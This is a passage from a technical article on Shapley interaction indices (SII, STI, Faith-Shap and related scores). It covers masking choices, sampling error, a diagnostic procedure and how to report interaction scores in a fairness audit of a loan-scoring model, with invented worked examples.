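When the fever is kept and the cough is masked, marginal masking draws the cough value from all patients, 50% of whom have a cough. Conditional masking draws it only from patients with a fever, 80% of whom have a cough. The symptoms reinforce each other under marginal masking but are partly redundant under conditional masking, which takes into account that a patient with one symptom is likely to have the other.

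The third row follows the main algorithm in *Explainable AI for Trees*, which uses the tree's branch weights to estimate the conditional averages. This tree tests for fever first. If the cough is masked, the algorithm uses the share of coughs among patients with a fever, as conditional masking would. If the fever is masked, it gives each branch a weight of one half, whether or not the patient has a cough. The result is 0.1 instead of −0.2. A tree that tested for cough first would make identical predictions, but the main effects, 0.4 for fever and 0.1 for cough, would swap.

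The paper also gives a second algorithm, which fills in masked features from background rows, as marginal masking does. Two sets of SHAP values for the same tree can therefore come from different games.

Changing the baseline can also reverse the sign of a pair's score. Suppose a model computes the price of a delivery as distance times weight, and the parcel weighs 3 kg and travels 4 km. With zeros as the baseline, the pair's score is 12, because the price is zero unless both features are present. With averages of 6 km and 2 kg as the baseline, the price is 12 with both features masked, 8 with only the distance present, 18 with only the weight present and 12 with both present. The pair's score is then $12-8-18+12=-2$.

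Masking with the average input can give a different result from averaging the outputs. If the data consist of one parcel of 1 kg going 3 km and another of 3 kg going 9 km, the averages are still 2 kg and 6 km. But the average price is 15, while the price at the average weight and distance is 12, so marginal masking gives the pair a score of +1. *Explainable AI for Trees* notes of its benchmarks that masking with averages approximates the conditional expectation only if the model is linear, an assumption that random resampling doesn't need.

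Two explanations describe different games if any of their outputs $v(S)$ differ, so the reliable test is to compare those outputs, starting with the empty coalition and the single features. The efficiency sums don't help to identify the mask. In the fever example, they are 0.6 under all three masks that use the patient data.

Auditors who have only the scores can use a weaker test. For a given game, all efficient indices give a feature the same total, its Shapley value, so if the totals differ between two exact explanations, the games must differ. However, different games can also produce equal totals. For example, fever and cough each total 0.3 under both marginal and conditional masking.

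With marginal masking, the choice of background rows also matters. Thies and colleagues use 50 rows for their larger tables, and *Explainable AI for Trees* uses 200 in its experiments. A new random draw gives a slightly different game, so explanations being compared should use the same rows.

### Sampling error

When there are too many coalitions to evaluate, the software must estimate the scores. It usually samples random orderings for SII and STI and fits a regression for Faith-Shap. Fumagalli and colleagues point out that the regression makes better use of each model call, because each output helps to estimate every score.

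Tsai and colleagues count this as an advantage of Faith-Shap and say their experiments confirm it. But the estimator changes along with the index, so such a comparison doesn't show that SII or STI is inherently harder to estimate. It also doesn't show how far apart the exact scores are.

SHAP-IQ removes the difference in estimators by using one method for every cardinal index. It evaluates the smallest and largest coalitions exactly, samples from the rest and weights each output according to the index. The estimates are unbiased. With $K$ samples, the probability that a score is off by more than $\epsilon$ is at most

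$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K\epsilon^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single sample's contribution. Halving $\epsilon$ therefore takes four times as many samples for the same guarantee.

Using the same samples for two indices gives a much more precise estimate of the difference between them. In the spam filter, SII gives each pair 0 and Faith-Shap gives it −0.1. Suppose we estimate each score separately by averaging the pair's derivatives, which are +1, −1 or 0, over random contexts. We would need more than 500 contexts for each index to separate the scores by two standard errors, although the game has only 16 coalitions. If we instead draw one set of contexts with the SII weights and reweight them for Faith-Shap, each context contributes −0.1, −0.2 or 0 to the difference between the scores, and the variance of the estimated difference is about 200 times smaller.

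A correct efficiency sum doesn't mean that the estimates are accurate. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that SHAP-IQ keeps the sum correct for k-SII and STI, however few samples it uses, because the sampling errors in the individual scores cancel in the total. SHAP-IQ does not preserve the sum for Faith-Shap, so an incorrect sum there may be only sampling error. The regression method for Faith-Shap imposes the correct sum as a constraint, so its estimates always pass this check.

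The best estimator depends on the number of features, the size of the groups and the number of model calls available. Thies and colleagues compared ProxySHAP with five earlier methods and report that it consistently had the lowest relative squared error, often by several orders of magnitude. Their map of the best method for each dataset shows some exceptions, however. KernelSHAP-IQ, which estimates SII by weighted regression, did better on pairs in three datasets with roughly 30 features (soybeans, the ionosphere and student dropout) when many model calls were available.

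KernelSHAP-IQ becomes impractical for larger inputs because its regression has a term for every group of features. There are 435 pairs among 30 features and 4,950 among 100. ProxySHAP avoids this problem. Many of the tabular games used to test it are based on boosted-tree models, which may favour ProxySHAP because it also uses boosted trees. Thies and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias and report that ProxySHAP's advantage persisted for other kinds of model.

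Their analysis also shows how quickly the noise grows with group size. For SHAP-IQ's type of estimate, with all coalition sizes equally likely, the bound on the variance of an SII score is proportional to

$$\frac{n^{|S|-1}}{K}$$

for groups of two or more. With 30 features, a triple therefore needs about 30 times as many samples as a pair for the same bound, ignoring constants. The bound also grows with the square of the largest output. Adding 100 to every output of a model would leave its interaction scores unchanged, but it could make the estimates much noisier. Subtracting the baseline output first, as SHAP-IQ does, avoids this particular problem.

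The same kind of noise affects ProxySHAP's optional correction for what the proxy misses. On 32 tabular datasets, the correction could improve scores for pairs with up to 90 features if there were enough samples, but it worsened scores for triples with more than 30 features. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for games with fewer than 30 features. Two ProxySHAP results for the same index and input can therefore differ because only one includes the correction.

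The basic test for sampling error is to repeat the estimate with new samples, then with more samples. Random error changes from run to run and shrinks as the sample grows, while a difference caused by the definitions settles at a fixed value. Bias can also look stable, and only exact scores rule it out. For example, a Lasso penalty can shrink the scores in every run, and an uncorrected proxy can miss the same interaction every time.

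### A diagnostic procedure

Suppose one program gives a pair a score of 3 and another gives it 4. An auditor can look for the cause in this order:

1. **Fix the mask.** Choose one baseline or one set of background rows, and save the outputs $v(S)$ in a table. If both programs read this table instead of calling the model, they must be explaining the same game.
2. **Fix $k$ and the convention.** Use the same $k$ in both programs. Double the off-diagonal cells of a SHAP matrix and list each pair once. If one program prints SII with ordinary Shapley values, correct the main effects before comparing them with those of an efficient index.
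3. **Enumerate all coalitions on a small input.** Twelve features need only 4,096 model calls. Thies and colleagues enumerated games with up to 25 features, which have more than 33 million coalitions. For a longer input, the auditor can keep all but a dozen features permanently present. This is a smaller game, and it can miss interactions that appear only when the other features are masked, but it is the same game for both indices.
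4. **Check the sums.** Under an efficient index, the scores must sum to the prediction minus the baseline, and each feature's total must be its Shapley value. As a further check on the software, set $k$ to the number of features. Every efficient index should then return the Möbius coefficients.
5. **Call only the remaining difference definitional.** Look for the interactions of more than $k$ features that cause it, since two efficient indices can't differ without them.

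If the 3 and the 4 come from the cross with $c=12$, the first program has printed a raw SHAP cell, which holds half of the pair's interaction. Doubling it gives 6, so the first program's score goes from 1 below the second's to 2 above it. Both sets of scores sum to 15, and enumerating the eight coalitions rules out sampling error. The remaining gap of 2 comes from the different definitions of the indices. It disappears at $k=3$, where k-SII and STI both give the pair 0 and the triple 12.

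## Which index an auditor should report

If two indices still disagree after these checks, further computation will not resolve the disagreement, and the auditor has to choose between them. The indices measure somewhat different things about a model, so the choice should start from what the audit is meant to find out.

Suppose a lender's model scores loan applications using the applicant's ethnicity, postcode and income. Ethnicity is a protected attribute, meaning the law restricts discrimination based on it. The table gives invented scores for one applicant, where a higher score means a better application.

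| Other features present | Ethnicity masked | Ethnicity present | Effect of ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| income | 46 | 46 | 0 |
| postcode | 36 | 41 | +5 |
| postcode and income | 42 | 35 | −7 |

The applicant's score is 35, which is 5 below the baseline. The nonzero Möbius coefficients are 40 for the baseline, −4 for postcode, 6 for income, 5 for ethnicity with postcode, and −12 for all three features. With $k=2$, the indices give these scores:

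| Index | Ethnicity | Postcode | Income | Ethnicity & postcode | Ethnicity & income | Postcode & income | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SII | −1.5 | −5.5 | 2 | −1 | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| 2-SII and Faith-Shap | 2 | −2 | 8 | −1 | −6 | −6 | −5 |
| STI | 0 | −4 | 6 | 1 | −4 | −4 | −5 |

### Four audit questions

SII is the right index for an auditor who asks whether ethnicity counts for more or less once the lender knows the postcode. If the postcode is always masked, the Shapley value of ethnicity is 0. If the postcode is always present, the value is −1, the average of +5 and −7. The SII score for the pair is the second value minus the first, which is also −1. On average, knowing the postcode makes ethnicity count slightly against this applicant.

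This score doesn't depend on $k$ or on any other score in the report, so an auditor can publish it by itself. *shapiq* calls SII unsuitable for interpretation because it scores every group of features, and the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of features. That is a good reason not to print all the scores, but an audit of ethnicity and postcode needs only one.

The applicant is more likely to ask where her five points went. 2-SII accounts for all five with six scores that sum to −5, and its pair scores keep their SII meaning. It also fits existing practice, because SHAP already computes these scores for tree models. But 2-SII gives ethnicity a main effect of +2, although ethnicity never changes the score while the postcode is masked. The +2 offsets the negative pair scores. A lender who quoted it as a benefit of the applicant's ethnicity would mislead her, so this index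 works best when the report shows all the scores together.

A third question is whether ethnicity acts only jointly with the postcode. Detecting reliance on protected categories was part of the original motivation for STI. Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that single-feature scores can reveal whether a text model relies on words that connote a race, gender or religion. STI also separates a feature's effect alone from its effect in combination with others. Here it correctly gives ethnicity a main effect of 0, while the other indices give 2 or −1.5.

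However, a main effect of zero doesn't prove the "only". STI's main effect measures the effect of ethnicity on a fully masked application, whereas the claim covers adding ethnicity to any coalition without the postcode. There are two such coalitions here, and with 14 features there would be 4,096. The claim holds exactly when every group that contains ethnicity but not the postcode has a Möbius coefficient of zero. STI's pair scores can't settle it either. The score of −4 for ethnicity and income is a third of the −12 that belongs to all three features, so it isn't a counterexample.

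Finally, an auditor may want readers to be able to estimate what the model would do with less information, which is what Faith-Shap is designed for. Without the income, the applicant's true score is 41. The Faith-Shap scores for ethnicity, postcode and their interaction add up to 39, and the STI scores add up to 37. Over the six partly masked applications, the total squared error is 24 for Faith-Shap and 48 for STI. 2-SII does as well as Faith-Shap here because the game has only three features, but with more features it can do much worse.

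If the question is whether two features interact, the SII pair score is a reasonable default, because it is an average that weights every coalition size equally and can be interpreted without other scores. A score near zero still requires checking the separate derivatives, because those with opposite signs can cancel, as +5 and −7 nearly do in this example.

### Can the axioms decide?

Tsai and colleagues would object to treating the indices as equals. They regard Faith-Shap as the natural choice, an index that takes the view of the Shapley value as a best weighted fit and extends it to interactions.

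But the Shapley value has other descriptions that are just as familiar. It is a feature's average effect over random orderings, and also the feature's total when every Möbius coefficient is split equally among the members of its group. All three descriptions give the same number for single features, but not for pairs. Splitting each larger coefficient equally among pairs gives STI, and so does averaging the pair's derivative over random orderings. Averaging the derivative over orderings that treat the pair as one player gives SII. So the extension that seems natural depends on which description one starts from.

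Uniqueness theorems don't settle which index an auditor should report either. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) presents the theorems for STI and Faith-Shap side by side. Each theorem shows what follows from its extra requirement, but neither gives a reason to adopt that requirement.

Faithfulness alone also doesn't determine which index to report. Tsai and colleagues prove that if every coalition has a finite weight in the regression, linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom still leave two free parameters. The efficiency axiom is needed to single out Faith-Shap.

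One of the alternatives could be more useful to an auditor than Faith-Shap. Suppose the lender's records show that applicants fill in each field independently with probability $p$. The auditor can weight each coalition by how often it would occur,

$$\mu(S)=p^{|S|}(1-p)^{n-|S|},$$

and find the best fit under those weights. Tsai and colleagues show that weights of this kind satisfy the dummy axiom, and using the same $p$ for every feature also satisfies symmetry. The score for ethnicity and postcode is then the expected derivative when income is present with probability $p$:

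$$5(1-p)-7p=5-12p.$$

The score is +3.8 if applicants usually leave fields blank ($p=0.1$) and −5.8 if they nearly always complete them ($p=0.9$). The scores fitted at $p=0.9$ reproduce the predictions for the complete application and every application with one blank field to within 0.11 points. Faith-Shap matches the prediction for the complete application exactly but is off by 2 points whenever one field is blank. Its axioms give an auditor a reason to prefer it to this alternative only if the auditor needs the scores to sum exactly to the prediction minus the baseline.

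The axioms determine the general form of an index and, when they include the efficiency axiom, each feature's total. The auditor still has to decide how much each masked input should count, which depends on the purpose of the audit.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, reach a similar conclusion about methods that score single features. They say that asking which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. This is right when nobody has specified a purpose, but an index can be wrong for an audit with a definite question. For example, if the question is whether ethnicity acts alone, the 2-SII main effect of +2 is a bad answer, whatever axioms the auditor prefers.

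Fumagalli and colleagues call the definition of a unique Shapley interaction index an open research question. A new theorem might make one index more attractive mathematically, but the lender's auditor couldn't use it to decide whether mostly blank applications matter more than complete ones.

### Choosing after seeing the results

This freedom is a problem if someone with an interest in the outcome chooses the index after computing the scores. The same loan model and the same masks allow all of these scores for ethnicity and postcode:

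| Reported score | Ethnicity & postcode |
|---|---|
| k-SII, STI or Faith-Shap, $k=3$ | +5 |
| STI, $k=2$ | +1 |
| Raw SHAP cell | −0.5 |
| SII at any $k$; 2-SII or Faith-Shap, $k=2$ | −1 |
| Chaining index, $k=2$ | −3 |

A lender defending the model could report +1 or +5 and say that ethnicity and postcode work together in the applicant's favour. A critic could report −3 and say that they work together against her. Both would have computed their numbers correctly. None of these numbers shows that ethnicity lowers the score of her complete application by 7 points, which is probably what she most wants to know.

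A model with 14 features has 91 feature pairs. Two indices, two values of $k$ and two masks give up to eight scores for each pair, or up to 728 for a single applicant. Somebody who searches these for a convenient example will probably find one.

Before computing any scores, the auditor should fix the index, $k$, the mask, the applicants and the pairs, and decide how large a score has to be to count as a finding. A dated copy of these choices, held by someone outside the audit, would make later changes visible. If the auditor then finds a good reason to switch, such as a mask that produces impossible applications, they can report both sets of scores and explain the change.

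If the auditor fixes the method in advance, a developer who knows the mask could prepare for it. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues in which a model discriminates on real data but appears fair when LIME or KernelSHAP, two popular explanation methods, test it on masked inputs. The attack works because masked inputs often look unlike real ones, so the model can behave differently on them. It targets scores for single features, but interaction indices also rely on masked inputs and could be vulnerable too. The auditor should therefore keep the plan confidential until the lender has handed over a fixed version of the model. Filling masked fields with realistic combinations of values also makes the attack harder, although estimating those combinations introduces errors.

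### A proposed report

The following format is a proposal, not an established standard. The table shows it filled in for the loan application, assuming the auditor chose STI in advance.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does ethnicity affect the score only jointly with the postcode? |
| Index and convention | STI, $k=2$; full pair scores, each pair listed once; baseline of 40 listed separately |
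| Game | The model's score in points; masked features averaged over a stated set of background rows |
| Reconstruction error at $k=2$ | Total squared error of 48 over six partly masked inputs; largest error 4 points |
| Key pair under a second index | Ethnicity & postcode: +1 under STI, −1 under SII; smallest of the three pairs under both |
| Coalition values | All eight outputs |
| Answer | Yes: ethnicity changes the score only when the postcode is present |

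The reconstruction error measures how much the list of scores leaves out. If an efficient index has no error, all the efficient indices agree, but a large error means the choice of index may matter.

A squared error of 48 is hard to interpret without knowing how much the outputs vary. *HyperSHAP* (2025), which applies Shapley interactions to tuning machine-learning algorithms, instead uses a Shapley-weighted $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect fit and lower when the scores explain less of the variation. Over the loan model's six partly masked inputs, this $R^2$ is 0.67 for Faith-Shap and 0.34 for STI. In the tuning experiments, the $R^2$ values indicated that higher-order interactions were present but did not dominate.

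*HyperSHAP* uses Faith-Shap, which minimizes this weighted error by definition, so the error is a poor way to choose between indices. Auditors can still use it to detect when their chosen explanation fits the model poorly. Reporting the largest single error also helps, since an explanation can fit well on average but be far off on an important input.

The second index should weight the contexts differently from the first. 2-SII and Faith-Shap are a weak combination because they treat three-way interactions identically. SII and STI are a better combination, and for pairs at $k=2$ they also determine the chaining score. The chaining index has the density $2x$ and STI has $2(1-x)$, so their average is the flat density of SII. The chaining score is therefore twice the SII score minus the STI score, which for ethnicity and postcode is $2(-1)-1=-3$.

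Once the auditor has evaluated all the coalitions, they can compute a second index by changing the weights, without calling the model again. The derivative for ethnicity and postcode is $41-40-36+40=5$ with income masked and $35-46-42+46=-7$ with income present. STI weights these numbers by 2/3 and 1/3, and SII weights them by 1/2 each. The *shapiq* software can compute 18 indices and related concepts from one such set of outputs.

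Publishing the outputs, or the Möbius coefficients that encode the same information, lets readers apply whichever index they prefer. It is also the best protection against selective reporting, because readers can find the −7 that can't be seen from a pair score. For its benchmark, *shapiq* stores complete games with up to 16 players, or at most 65,536 outputs per game. If the outputs would expose confidential details about the model, the auditor could show them to an independent reviewer instead.

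When there are too many features to enumerate, the auditor can still report a pair's derivative with every other feature masked and with every other feature present. *InstaSHAP* calls these the inclusion value and the removal value. Computing both takes at most eight model outputs per pair, however many features there are. For ethnicity and postcode, the values are +5 and −7.

*InstaSHAP* also describes the Archipelago value, which is the average of the two, and finds it surprisingly good at detecting interactions that one of them would miss. Reporting both values is safer, because values of opposite sign can cancel in the average. But even both values don't show what happens between the extremes. In the spam filter that needs two of its four words, the derivative is +1 when neither of the other words is present and 0 when both are, but −1 when only one is.

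For the rest of the scores, the auditor needs a sampling method or a fitted approximation. Kang and colleagues give formulas that convert one set of Fourier coefficients into SII, STI or Faith-Shap scores, so computing a second index takes almost no extra work, as with the fitted trees of Thies and colleagues. Agreement between the two indices is not evidence that the approximation is accurate.

### How this compares with a published checklist

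Sarpong and Commey propose ten items to report in studies that explain predictions with scores for single features. They present the list as a suggestion to authors and reviewers, not as an agreed standard. The items cover the model and its output, the definition of a feature, the baseline, the masking, the sampling design, the axioms, the approximation error, sanity checks, tests of faithfulness and stability, and known failure modes.

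Much of this applies to interactions, but the list has no entry for $k$ or for the index, since scores for single features need neither. The closest item, on axioms, would not be enough here, because k-SII, STI and Faith-Shap share the four basic axioms. If a report listed only those, readers could not tell whether ethnicity and postcode scored +1 or −1.

They also recommend steps to take before calling a disagreement between two methods substantive. Researchers should check that both methods explain the same output with the same features, compare the masks and baselines, and measure the approximation error. For interaction scores, these checks should also cover the value of $k$ and the half-score convention.

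One of their worked examples is a model of default risk with 14 features. Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, and the sample entry includes a warning that Shapley values with marginal masking give too little credit to their joint effect. An interaction report could score the pair separately. With the example's 1,000 background rows, covering every coalition of the 14 features would take about 16 million model evaluations, which is practical for a tree ensemble. The auditor would still have to decide whether "joint effect" means an interaction in the model's formula or overlapping information in the data, and choose the mask accordingly.

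The proposed report should adopt the checklist's test of whether an explanation depends on what the model has learned. Researchers replace the model's parameters with random ones and recompute the scores. If the scores barely change, they are weak evidence about the trained model. An efficient index can pass every arithmetical check even if no one has run this test.

The checklist's first item, which asks for the exact output being explained, matters even more for interactions than for single features. Suppose two features each add 2 to a classifier's log-odds, starting from 0. On that scale they don't interact at all. Converted to probabilities, the outputs are 0.50 with neither feature, 0.88 with either one and 0.98 with both, so the pair's score is

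$$0.98-0.88-0.88+0.50=-0.28.$$

An auditor who fixes the index, $k$ and the mask, but not the output scale, can still make an interaction appear or disappear by choosing the scale after seeing the results.
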